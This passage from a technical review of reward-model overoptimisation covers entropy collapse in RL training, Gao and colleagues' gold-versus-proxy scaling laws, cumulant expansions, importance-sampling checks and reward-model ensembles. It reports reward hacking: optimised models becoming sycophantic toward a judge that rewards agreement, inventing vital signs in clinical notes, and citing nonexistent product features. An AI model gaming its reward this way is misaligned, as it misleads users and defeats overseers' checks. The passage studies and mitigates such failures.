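They fitted a and b on the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero, although they caution that the relation may not be universal, because other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or data. The relation also doesn't mean that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. When Jin and colleagues adjusted an entropy bonus during training to hold entropy near its original level, average accuracy on mathematics was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% when they let entropy collapse.

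Whether entropy rises or falls can depend on details of the training algorithm. GRPO, like PPO, stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since the replies were sampled. Jin and colleagues raised this limit from 20% to 28% and kept the model, training data and reward the same. Entropy then rose from 0.37 to 0.54 nats instead of falling to 0.018. The limit mostly affects rare tokens with positive advantages, and making these tokens more likely raises entropy. A calculation that uses only the base model and the reward would give the same result for both runs.

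Entropy need not move steadily in one direction either. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to act as agents in a simulated household and an online shop. Entropy fell while the models learned the required format for their actions, then rose sharply, and afterwards repeatedly fell and rose. They attribute this to correct and incorrect action sequences having similar internal representations. When training makes an incorrect sequence less likely, it also makes similar correct ones less likely. These correct sequences had high probabilities, so the covariance between log-probability and its rate of change turns negative and entropy rises. The more varied sequences that follow resemble each other less, so training against incorrect ones affects correct ones less until the policy becomes concentrated again.

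In this case the covariance law still correctly describes the change in entropy, but the change in log-probability no longer follows the reward. Li and colleagues found that repeated sentences and references to nonexistent product features became more common as entropy rose, so the additional entropy was not useful variety.

### Which solutions disappear

A loss of entropy can come from abandoning errors or from abandoning good alternatives. For pass/fail rewards, Yu and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. If p is the success rate and h(p) is the entropy of the outcome itself, whether pass or fail, the entropy of whole replies is

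h(p) + p·H(replies that pass) + (1 − p)·H(replies that fail).

An ideal tilt changes only the success rate p and leaves the entropy within the passing replies and within the failing replies fixed. Suppose passing replies have an entropy of 20 nats, failing replies have 30, and p rises from 10% to 90%. Total entropy falls by 8 nats, although the model has lost no correct solutions. A model that has narrowed to fewer correct solutions could show the same drop, so total entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

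Yu and colleagues therefore measured the variety of correct solutions directly. They grouped correct answers with valid reasoning by mathematical strategy, then took the exponential of the entropy across strategies. This gives an effective number of strategies: two equally common strategies count as 2, and two unequally common ones count as fewer than 2. Relative to the untrained model, the trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of this number at 3 billion parameters, and between 85.9% and 96.2% at 7 billion. A problem with two equally common strategies would keep about 84% if the split became 79 to 21. These losses are modest, but an ideal tilt would have kept 100%, so they are a departure from the tilt that the cumulant series would not predict, however many terms it included.

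Token entropy predicted this loss poorly. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies of the six training methods but retained 96.0% of strategies. KL-Cov, a related method that adds a KL penalty on tokens with high covariance, preserved more entropy late in training but retained 94.8%. The differences are small and could be due to chance.

The loss of strategies may matter most when a user can sample many answers and check them. Yu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 64 attempts solved a problem from MATH500, a set of competition problems. Methods that retained more strategies did better, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six methods at the smaller model size and 1.0 across five at the larger. GTPO, which retained the fewest strategies, reduced this rate from 92.8% to 85.6% at the smaller size, even though it raised single-answer accuracy from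 48.6% to 61.0%. Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory, and comparing so few methods can't show that the lost strategies caused the decline.

Jin and colleagues found the same combination on MATH500 when they updated the model four times on each batch of replies. The average success rate rose from 44% to 72%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. An ideal tilt on these problems would raise the success rate on each one, so it could not lower that share. But these were test problems, so part of the decline may come from how training on other problems generalised. With one update per batch, the share rose to 96.8% and the average success rate to 78%.

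## Experiments with a known true reward

The feature developers most want to predict is the true quality of a model's replies. Checking such a prediction takes many quality judgements, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges, and later researchers adopted the same design.

### The founding experiment

The stand-in, which they call the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or with PPO. The gold score first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,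 two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, to test the formula's predictions.

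These curves are averages over many prompts. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 against a small proxy chose "A sponge". Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored higher and the gold model scored much lower. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which had the highest gold score of all.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward. No policy gains more proxy reward at a given divergence than the tilt by the proxy, so these PPO runs, most of which had no KL penalty, were far from that ideal. The researchers point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without increasing the reward. At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the true reward, though they warn that this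 may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also warn that their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. An infinite slope contradicts the covariance prediction. It also contradicts the square-root bound, which says that near the base model no policy can raise the true reward by more than √2·d times that reward's standard deviation. This matters when the formula is applied to small steps, as Gao and colleagues do to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the formula adds b·d·log k to the final true reward, which grows without limit as k increases. They caution that this can hold only up to some maximum k. With the best-of-n formula, the total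 could never exceed a·d.

### The coefficients as cumulants

For a tilt by the proxy, the series from the earlier sections give a and b directly. What follows is a derivation, not something that Gao and colleagues report. Write q for the true reward, r for the proxy, and σ and g for the proxy's standard deviation and skewness. To second order, the gain in true reward is

t·Cov₀(q,r) + (t²/2)·k(q,r,r).

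The series that converts distance into tilt strength gives tσ = √2·d − (2g/3)·d² + …. Substituting this into the gain and collecting powers of d gives d·(a − b·d), with

a = √2·Cov₀(q,r)/σ

b = (2g/3)·Cov₀(q,r)/σ − k(q,r,r)/σ².

The covariance of true and proxy reward therefore sets the initial slope. The bend comes from their third joint cumulant and the skewness of the proxy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove the same formula for small KL divergences.

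If the two rewards are jointly normal, b is zero. If the proxy is unskewed, b is positive when k(q,r,r) is negative, meaning that replies with extreme proxy scores, high or low, are worse than those with middling scores. This can happen because the high-scoring replies are bad, or because the low-scoring ones are terrible and the high-scoring ones are only good. A positive b shows that the gain is slowing, but not that it will reverse.

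Even a perfect proxy can have a positive b. If r equals q, the formula reduces to b = −gσ/3, which is positive for any left-skewed reward. The quadratic then has the false peak described in the section on skewness. Gao and colleagues interpret the a term as the loss caused by noise in the proxy, and the b term mostly as the proxy's failure on replies unlike its training data. At least near the base model, b also depends on the shape of the reward distribution, so its size alone doesn't measure how badly the proxy fails.

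Depending on the signs of a and b, the curve can take four shapes near the start: a rise that speeds up, a rise that slows and may reverse, a steady decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) attributes a similar list to Khalaf and colleagues and concludes that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce the same shape. For example, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant on every reply still ranks them all correctly.

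### Why a fit out to 10 nats cannot confirm the expansion

It is tempting to take the success of d·(a − b·d) as evidence for the cumulant series. But the series describes the curve near d = 0, while a fit chooses whatever a and b work best over the whole range. Suppose the proxy is normal with standard deviation 1, and the average true reward of replies with proxy score r is

0.6·r − 0.03·(r³ − 3r).

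Under a tilt of strength t, the true reward then rises by exactly 0.6t − 0.03t³, and the KL divergence is t²/2. The reward has no t² term, so the correct b is zero. A least-squares fit of d·(a − b·d) between 0 and 10 nats explains 95% of the variation, but it gives b = 0.36 and an initial slope that is 40% too high.

| Gain in true reward | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 3.3 nats | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
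| Exact | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic fitted up to 10 nats | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Covariance prediction | 0.27 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 2.68 |

The fitted curve summarises the whole experiment fairly well but predicts the effects of light optimisation poorly. The covariance prediction is accurate for light optimisation but useless beyond about 3 nats.

The best-of-n data have two further limitations. Best-of-n tilts the distribution by the logarithm of the rank, so its initial slope depends on the covariance of true reward with log rank, not with the proxy score. The smallest possible step, from one sample to two, also covers 0.19 nats, so experiments with whole numbers of samples and rarely tied scores cannot get closer to the origin.

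### A test within 0.1 nats

Choi and colleagues tested the expansion at much smaller distances, using summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. One rater's scores were the proxy, and the average of the other raters' scores was the true reward. In a further test, scores from the language model GPT-4o were the proxy. They estimated the two coefficients on 30% of the items, predicted the gain from tilting the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average prediction error at 0.10 nats divided by the average gain.

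| Error as a share of the gain | Covariance term only | With the second term |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 14% | 8% |
| Translations | 15% | 10% |
| Stories | 5% | 4% |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 24% | 17% |

The second term helped in all four cases, although the improvement for stories, averaged over five distances, was small enough to be due to chance. Part of each error comes from estimating the coefficients on a small sample, so the first column overstates the covariance prediction's error from ignoring higher terms. Even so, the correction removed up to 44% of the error, though it was typically only 1–13% of the predicted gain. The researchers tilted all items together rather than separately for each prompt, so some of the gain may come from favouring easy items, which training a model cannot do.

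A few extreme scores can make estimates of the second coefficient unreliable. When the researchers raised 1% of the proxy scores for stories by eight standard deviations, the estimates no longer resembled those from the clean data (correlation −0.11). They recommend reporting the prediction with and without the second term when scores are heavy-tailed or the coefficient's confidence interval includes zero.

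They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. One public reward model ranked the replies for training, and another served as the true reward. At an average distance of 0.04 nats, the true reward rose by about half as much as under an ideal tilt at the same distance. The forecast with the second term was closer to the actual result, but the covariance term alone was closer to the ideal tilt. So adding the second term improved the forecast partly because its error happened to offset the shortfall in training.

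### Errors that are independent of quality

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward eventually fell. Under an exact tilt, random proxy error of any size cannot cause this if it is independent of quality and has finite exponential averages.

To prove it, write the proxy as r = q + e, where the error e is independent of the true reward q across the base model's replies, and E₀[exp(t·q)] and E₀[exp(t·e)] are both finite. Tilting multiplies the joint probability of q and e by exp(t·q)·exp(t·e). One factor involves only q and the other only e, so the two remain independent at every t. The slope of the average true reward is therefore

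Covₜ(q, q + e) = Varₜ(q) + Covₜ(q, e) = Varₜ(q).

A variance can't be negative, so the true reward never falls. The factor exp(t·e) also cancels from the average of q, so at a given t the true reward is exactly what optimising q directly would achieve. This extends the earlier result for normal noise to any light-tailed distribution at tilt strengths where both averages are finite. But the error adds to the KL divergence, which is now the sum of the divergences from tilting q and from tilting e.

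Gao and colleagues' linear relation for normal rewards, described earlier, is narrower because it concerns the average true reward of replies with a given proxy score. They also prove that the relation holds approximately if the true reward is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. As that range narrows, the error becomes negligible relative to the noise's variance.

If the noise has another shape, a higher proxy score can mean lower quality even when the noise is independent. Suppose half of a model's replies are correct and score 1, the wrong ones score 0, and a fault in the reward model adds 2 points to a random 1% of replies. Replies that score 1 are all correct, and replies that score 2 are all wrong. Under best-of-n, the chance of a correct reply rises to 96% at n = 7, drops to 75% at n = 138, and then climbs again as more of the selected replies score 3. Under a tilt, the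 share of correct replies is exp(t)/(1 + exp(t)), the same as without the fault.

A fall in true reward under an exact tilt therefore shows that the error depends on quality or lacks finite exponential averages. A fall under best-of-n or under PPO without a KL penalty doesn't show this, because neither method is a tilt by the proxy score. Gao and colleagues nevertheless think that error that depends on quality caused most of the decline. Their example is a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

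A proxy's error can do harm if it depends on the true reward, even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose half the replies are good, with a true reward of 1 that the proxy reports exactly. The others have a true reward of 0, but their proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error averages zero for both good and bad replies, so it is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimisation changes the log-odds of a good reply by t − 2t², so the share of good replies peaks at 53% when t is 0.25, returns to 50% at t = 0.5 and drops to 27% at t = 1. The share falls because optimisation increasingly selects bad replies that the proxy scores too highly.

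The average error under the base model can therefore be a poor guide. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out that, for reward models in general, accuracy on the base model's outputs does not ensure a good tilted policy, because the exponential can magnify mild errors where the reward is high.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a small fraction of replies are bad but have a higher proxy reward than the rest. If 1% of replies are bad, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 1, and all others have zero for both, the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.04. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. At t = 5, bad replies make up 60% of the output, so the average true reward has fallen from −0.01 to −0.60, whereas covariance predicts −0.06. When the bad replies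 take many different forms, the number of base-model samples that must be labelled to correct the proxy grows in inverse proportion to how rare those replies are. The researchers propose labelling samples from a distribution that favours replies which optimisation might make common.

Errors among the highest-scoring replies matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates win rates for proxies that misjudge different parts of the reward range. If a proxy is wrong about the best replies, the policy looks acceptable at small KL divergences, but its win rate collapses at larger ones. If a proxy ranks only the top 10% of replies correctly, the win rate still approaches the optimum at moderate divergences. Covariance under the base model gives the top replies little weight because they are rare, so the covariance can be high for the first proxy and low for the second.

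### From reinforcement learning to direct alignment

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They used GPT-4's judgement of each summary against a reference summary as the true reward. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and models with loose KL constraints often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

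Gao and colleagues' formula with log d fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula with log d, even though their slopes at the origin are completely different. Data of this kind can establish that a curve has a hump but are weak evidence about its shape near the base model.

### How much gain the preference data can support

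Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then optimised against each by best-of-n and by reweighting samples. For each proxy they recorded the highest average true reward at any optimisation strength. With M comparisons, this peak followed

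constant + slope × √(log M).

The formula explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels always matched the gold scores. It explained 95–96% when the researchers drew labels at random according to the difference in gold scores, which changed about a third of the labels.

The paper derives the square root from a model with normally distributed true rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so they can at most identify the best of those replies. The highest of m independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2·log m) above the mean. The KL divergence also limits the gain through the square-root bound, and the smaller of the two limits applies. More optimisation therefore helps only until the divergence reaches roughly log M, minus an allowance for comparisons irrelevant to the prompt. Without the fitted constant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by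 only 40%.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the square root than the fit suggests. As M rises from 600 to 300,000, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over that range. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square root, and it did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. In tests, the square root fitted better than log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Formulas proportional to M or √M fitted far worse in every case.

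The good fit does not show that rewards are normal, either. On the four prompts whose skewness the researchers measured, the gold scores also departed from a normal distribution in the tails. An average peak over 128 prompts can follow a formula derived from normal rewards even if the individual distributions are not normal. The fit is even weaker evidence about the mean reward at a particular tilt strength on a particular prompt, because that mean depends on the tail.

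### Reweighting samples as a check on the covariance prediction

The same experiment shows how developers can test the covariance prediction before training. The researchers applied the reweighting by exp(t·r) from the opening section to 8,192 base-model replies for each of 128 test prompts. This calculation uses the full exponential, so it includes the covariance, the skewness and every later term. A developer can compute both the reweighted result and the covariance prediction from the same replies. If the two differ by more than the sampling error, the higher-order terms matter at that t.

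Statisticians call this method importance sampling. To detect when too few replies have most of the weight, they usually compute the effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of replies if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single reply has all the weight. In a large pool, it is Z(t)²/Z(2t) times the number of replies. For a normal reward, that factor is exp(−t²σ²), or exp(−2·KL).

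| Normal reward, 8,192 replies | 0.5 nats | 1 nat | 2 nats | 3 nats | 4.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt strength tσ | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.45 | 3 |
| Effective share of the pool | 37% | 14% | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Effective number of replies | 3,014 | 1,109 | 150 | 20 | 1 |

With 8,192 replies, the check is precise up to a KL divergence of about 2 nats and nearly useless at 4. Best-of-64 has an effective sample size of about 254 from the same pool, compared with 14 for a tilt by a normally distributed reward at the same KL divergence.

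The weighted pool can also be at most log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the original pool, a limit it reaches when all the weight falls on one reply. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives minimum sample sizes from limits of this kind. The estimated reward also can't exceed the highest reward in the pool, which for 8,192 normal rewards is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. At tσ = 4, the mean under the true tilt is 4 standard deviations above the original mean, so the weighted average almost always falls short. The levelling-off in plots that extend this far therefore comes from the finite pool, not the policy.

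The required pool size depends on the measure of error. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided that the logarithm of the density ratio doesn't vary too much under the new policy. For a normal reward, that logarithm has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), so the threshold is very imprecise. At 4.5 nats, exp(KL) is only 90, but a change of one standard deviation in the logarithm multiplies or divides this by 20.

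The effective sample size gives a stricter standard. It depends on the chi-square divergence, an average of squared density ratios, which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses to derive sample sizes. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that squaring lets rare, very large weights dominate, whereas the KL divergence dampens them by averaging their logarithms. The squared error can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite. For the right-skewed exponential reward from the section on skewness, this happens at t = 0.5, only 0.31 nats from the base model. With a pass/fail reward, the two standards agree at high t because the correct replies all have the same weight. If the base success rate is 1%, the effective sample size levels off at about 1% of the pool as t increases.

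A high effective sample size can also mislead, because it is computed from the same replies as the estimate. In the three-score example of sycophancy, one answer in 200 is an excellent correction that scores 10. If the pool happens to contain none of these, its effective sample size at t = 1 is about 82% of the pool, while the correct figure for a large pool is 0.5%. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that such errors are unavoidable when the pool is much smaller than exp(KL). For any such tilt, they construct a yes-or-no feature that is rare under the tilted policy but, with high probability, present in every reply that carries weight in the pool.

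With few replies per prompt, the method underestimates the rise in mean reward, and averaging over more prompts reduces the noise in the estimate but not this bias. With one reply per prompt, that reply gets all the weight whatever its score, so the method predicts no change. The bias remains with 16 replies. The within-prompt covariance estimate is unbiased because it divides by 15 instead of 16. When the two calculations disagree in this situation, the cause may be the small number of replies per prompt and not a failure of the covariance prediction.

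## Uncertain reward models: variance and skewness as corrections to the reward

So far, a reward model has given each reply a single score, and cumulants have described how the scores vary across replies. A developer who trains several reward models gets several scores for the same reply. These scores also have cumulants, which the developer can use before optimising to lower the reward for replies on which the models disagree.

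*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles of reward models as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Developers train the members with different random seeds, and sometimes on different resamplings of the preference data, then take the variance of the members' scores as the uncertainty.

In this section, p is the distribution of possible scores for one reply y, with mean m(y) and variance v(y). This variance is separate from the variance of m(y) across replies. If the scores from ten reward models differ widely on every reply but their average is always the same, v(y) is large while the variance of m(y) is zero.

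### An optimistic and a robust score

A developer optimising against an uncertain reward must reduce p to one number per reply. If the developer trusts p and wants to maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty, that number should be m(y) at every tilt strength, because the reward enters the objective linearly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two alternatives to m(y).

The optimistic one treats optimisation as a problem in probability. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero, and suppose that a reply with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability exp(t·r). By Bayes' rule, the distribution of base-model replies that count as optimal is the tilted policy. If r is uncertain, the probability becomes the average of exp(t·r) over p. A single score has the same effect if its exponential equals that average, which gives

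r_opt = (1/t) · log E_p[exp(t·r)].

The robust alternative imagines an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average score as low as possible, but pays for moving away from p:

r_rob = minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + (1/t) · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Apart from the reversed sign of the reward, this is the problem that the tilted policy solves. The adversary's best choice is therefore proportional to p·exp(−t·r), and substituting it gives

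r_rob = −(1/t) · log E_p[exp(−t·r)].

Both formulas contain the logarithm of an exponential average, so they expand in the cumulants of p. With c₃ and c₄ for the third and fourth cumulants,

r_opt = m + t·v/2 + t²·c₃/6 + t³·c₄/24 + …

r_rob = m − t·v/2 + t²·c₃/6 − t³·c₄/24 + …

Replacing t with −t turns one series into the other. The variance and fourth-cumulant terms change sign because they contain odd powers of t, while the third-cumulant term contains t² and keeps its sign. Variance means that the score could be much higher or much lower than m, so it raises the optimist's result and lowers the adversary's. Positive skewness makes very high scores more likely than very low ones, which raises both results.

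If p is normal, the series stops at the variance and the robust score is m − t·v/2. Subtracting a multiple of the variance was already a common rule, which the paper credits to Coste and colleagues (2024), but developers had to tune the multiplier. The paper proposes t/2, half the inverse of the KL coefficient, as a principled default. This value assumes that the adversary has the same KL coefficient as the policy. The paper makes that assumption for simplicity and notes that the two coefficients have different roles. Doubling the adversary's coefficient would halve the penalty, so the theory doesn't determine how pessimistic a developer should be. The paper also reports no experiments that could help developers decide.

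The penalty also matters little under light optimisation. In the tilt, t multiplies the score, so the variance enters the exponent as −t²·v/2. With the robust score, the average of a feature f then shifts by

t·Cov₀(f,m) + (t²/2) · [k(f,m,m) − Cov₀(f,v)] + …

The covariance prediction depends only on the mean scores. Disagreement between the models first appears in the t² term, where it discourages features that are common among disputed replies. With the optimistic score, the minus sign inside the bracket becomes a plus.

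### Ten reward models and a suspect answer

The paper illustrates the robust score with an ensemble of ten reward models, in which eight give a suspect answer a high score and two flag it. If the eight score it 4 and the two score it 0, the mean is 3.2, the variance is 2.56 and the third cumulant is −6.1.

| Score of the suspect answer | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
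| Mean | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| With the variance term | 2.88 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| With the variance and skewness terms | 2.82 | 2.30 | 0.90 | −3.46 | −9.86 |
| Exact robust score | 2.82 | 2.35 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Up to t = 1.8, the variance-corrected score is too high because it ignores the negative skewness. If all ten models give a rival answer 1.7, the variance-corrected score at t = 1 ranks the suspect answer above the rival, the reverse of the exact ranking. Beyond t = 1.8, the variance-corrected score is too low, and beyond t = 2.5 it is negative, although no model gave the answer a negative score. Adding the skewness term reduces the error up to t = 0.5 but increases it at t = 1. The scores take only two values, like a pass/fail reward, and the series converges only up to t = 0.86.

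The effect on the policy can be large. Suppose that suspect answers make up 5% of the base model's output and that all ten reward models score every other answer at 0. At t = 1, suspect answers rise to 56% of the output if the developer uses the mean, 26% with the variance correction and 20% with the exact robust score. At t = 3, they make up 99.9% with the mean, 0.8% with the variance correction and 21% with the exact robust score.

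As t grows, the exact robust score approaches 0, the lowest score in the ensemble, so the paper describes worst-case optimisation, which always uses the lowest score, as a limit of the robust score. But the two rules lead to different policies. The robust score falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the tilt multiplies it by t, so the share of suspect answers stays at 21%, whereas using the lowest score would keep it at 5%. The lower share is better only if the flags are justified, and none of these formulas can be used to determine whether the two models or the eight are right.

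The paper suggests that variance penalties work in practice because real ensembles are reasonably symmetric and have a single peak. That inference is weak when developers tune the multiplier, because tuning can compensate for skewness. In this example, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.65 gives the suspect answer its exact robust score at t = 1. The paper also notes that tuning may compensate for variances that don't match the true uncertainty.

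The exact formula also gives too high a result on average when applied to the scores from a small ensemble. Suppose each newly trained model has a 20% chance of flagging the suspect answer. In an ensemble of five, there is a 33% chance that no model flags it, and the answer then gets a score of 4 with no penalty. At t = 1, the formula's average result over such ensembles is 2.15, while the correct value is 1.54. The variance correction, computed with an unbiased sample variance, averages 1.92, which is closer. This supports the paper's advice to stop at the variance for small ensembles, at least at moderate t.

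### Replacing an expensive reward with cheap ones

Cumulants also describe what a developer loses by optimising, as Sargood and colleagues do, a mixture of proxy rewards that are easy to obtain instead of a true reward that is harder to obtain. Base-model outputs with the same proxy scores can differ in true reward. The conditional mean and conditional variance are the mean and variance of the true reward among such outputs.

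The researchers measure the loss by the KL divergence from the ideal policy, tilted by the true reward, to the policy tilted by the mixture. To second order in t, it is

(t²/2) · (average conditional variance + variance of the mixture's error),

where the error is the difference between the mixture and the conditional mean. Better fitting can remove the error, but only more informative rewards can reduce the average conditional variance.

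The mixture that minimises this divergence has the optimistic form,

(1/t) · log E₀[exp(t · true reward) | cheap scores] = conditional mean + (t/2) · conditional variance + …

The ideal policy favours the best outputs in each group, so a group with more varied true rewards gains more probability overall. Ordinary regression estimates only the conditional mean and misses this effect. The omitted term changes the score by t/2 times the conditional variance. Putting that difference into the second-order formula gives an additional loss of

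(t⁴/8) · variance of the conditional variance.

The loss from using the conditional mean is fourth order, so under light optimisation it is far smaller than the loss from information missing from the easily obtained rewards. For example, suppose these rewards sort outputs into two equally common groups. In one group, the true reward is always 0, and in the other it is equally often 1 and −1. At t = 0.5, the loss from missing information is 0.059 nats, and using the conditional mean adds 0.002. At t = 2, the two losses are 0.48 and 0.18 nats.

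A policy can be closer to the ideal one without earning more reward. In this example, the optimal mixture favours the group with varied rewards, but good and bad outputs remain equally common within that group, so the average true reward stays at 0. Any policy that reweights outputs only by their proxy scores has an average true reward equal to its average of the conditional mean reward given the score. Among such policies, tilting by this conditional mean therefore maximises true reward minus the KL penalty at every t.

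Sargood and colleagues tested learned mixtures on image generation, among other tasks. The target reward was a 7-billion-parameter model's judgement of how well an image matched a prompt, and the mixtures combined scores from four smaller models. In the main comparison, which covered seven prompts, a weighted sum fitted to 32 scored images per prompt left an average divergence of 0.466 nats from the ideal policy at t = 1, slightly more than the 0.436 from equal weights. With 256 scored images per prompt, the weighted sum's divergence fell to 0.415 nats, and a small neural network's fell from 0.488 to 0.372. These results are consistent with fitting error accounting for a substantial part of the divergence when few images are scored.

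These figures describe ideal tilts, which the researchers estimated by reweighting unsteered images. The images they generated with the weighted sum didn't improve in the same way. Their average reward was further from the ideal policy's with 256 scored images than with 32, because images for several prompts overshot the target at the chosen steering strength. Reweighting was less reliable for twelve other prompts the researchers considered. For one of these, a golden retriever on a beach, the effective sample size was 1 out of 8,192 images.

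### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members make different mistakes. Each model's score can be written as the true reward, plus an error common to all the models, plus an error of its own. The variance across the ensemble measures only the individual errors, as does every higher cumulant. Averaging over more models reduces the individual errors but leaves the common error unchanged.

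If all ten models score the suspect answer at 4 when its true reward is 0, the variance of its scores is zero and every correction leaves the score at 4. At t = 1, the answer's share of the output rises from 5% to 74%. A variance penalty can even favour such errors, because it lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar replies on which the models disagree, without lowering the scores of errors that all the models share.

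Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same human comparisons. If raters preferred longer answers, every member can learn to reward length, whatever its random seed. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) for the finding that ensembles can share failure modes, and for evidence that worst-case optimisation can do worse than optimising the mean when an ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

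Correcting a shared error requires outside information, such as labels from a better judge. As described earlier, Dandapanthula and colleagues label outputs that optimisation might make common, a method they call envelope sampling. They prove that, after the proxy has been corrected, the loss in true reward minus the KL penalty is at most

(t/2) · coverage · variance of the remaining error.

The variance is computed over the distribution that the labelled outputs are drawn from. Coverage is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any tilted policy between the corrected and ideal ones to its probability under that distribution.

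For a given coverage and remaining error, the bound doubles when t doubles. But it does not identify a best t, and the researchers take t from the training settings. The actual loss does not always rise with t. In one of their simulations, where the labels came from the base model and missed most of the proxy's errors, the loss was 0.72 at t = 0.5, 3.39 at t = 2 and 1.80 at t = 6. It fell between t = 2 and t = 6 because the KL penalty has less weight in the objective at large t.

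The researchers also tested the method on sycophancy. A language model chose between the correct answer and a false one that the user believed, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting by the judge's score at t = 4 raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with true ones on 256 draws from the base model. Few of these draws were wrong answers, and the error rate stayed above 33%. When they used envelope sampling to choose the 256 draws, the error rate was 2.1%.

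In a more realistic test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and another model scored them for completeness. The scoring rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so it overvalued notes with invented ones. The researchers had a third model rewrite the rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, then trained the writer on the new scores. When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of the writer's notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, it fell to 1.0%. An ensemble of scorers using the original rubric would probably have missed the problem, since all would have rewarded the same invented details. However, the labels came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because physician review was unavailable at that scale, so the experiment can't detect mistakes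 that model shares with the scorer.

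## Heavy-tailed reward errors: a large shift at almost no KL

Every correction so far assumes that E₀[exp(t·r)] is finite for some positive t. For a heavy-tailed reward it is infinite for every positive t, so no tilted policy exists and the covariance prediction has no range of validity, even if its variances and covariances are finite.

Suppose rewards follow a power law that starts at 1, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. Half of the replies score below 1.26, one in a thousand scores above 10, and one in a million scores above 100. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. The density is 3/r⁴, so Z(t) is the integral of 3·exp(t·r)/r⁴. The integrand falls until r = 4/t and then grows without limit, so the integral is infinite for every t > 0.

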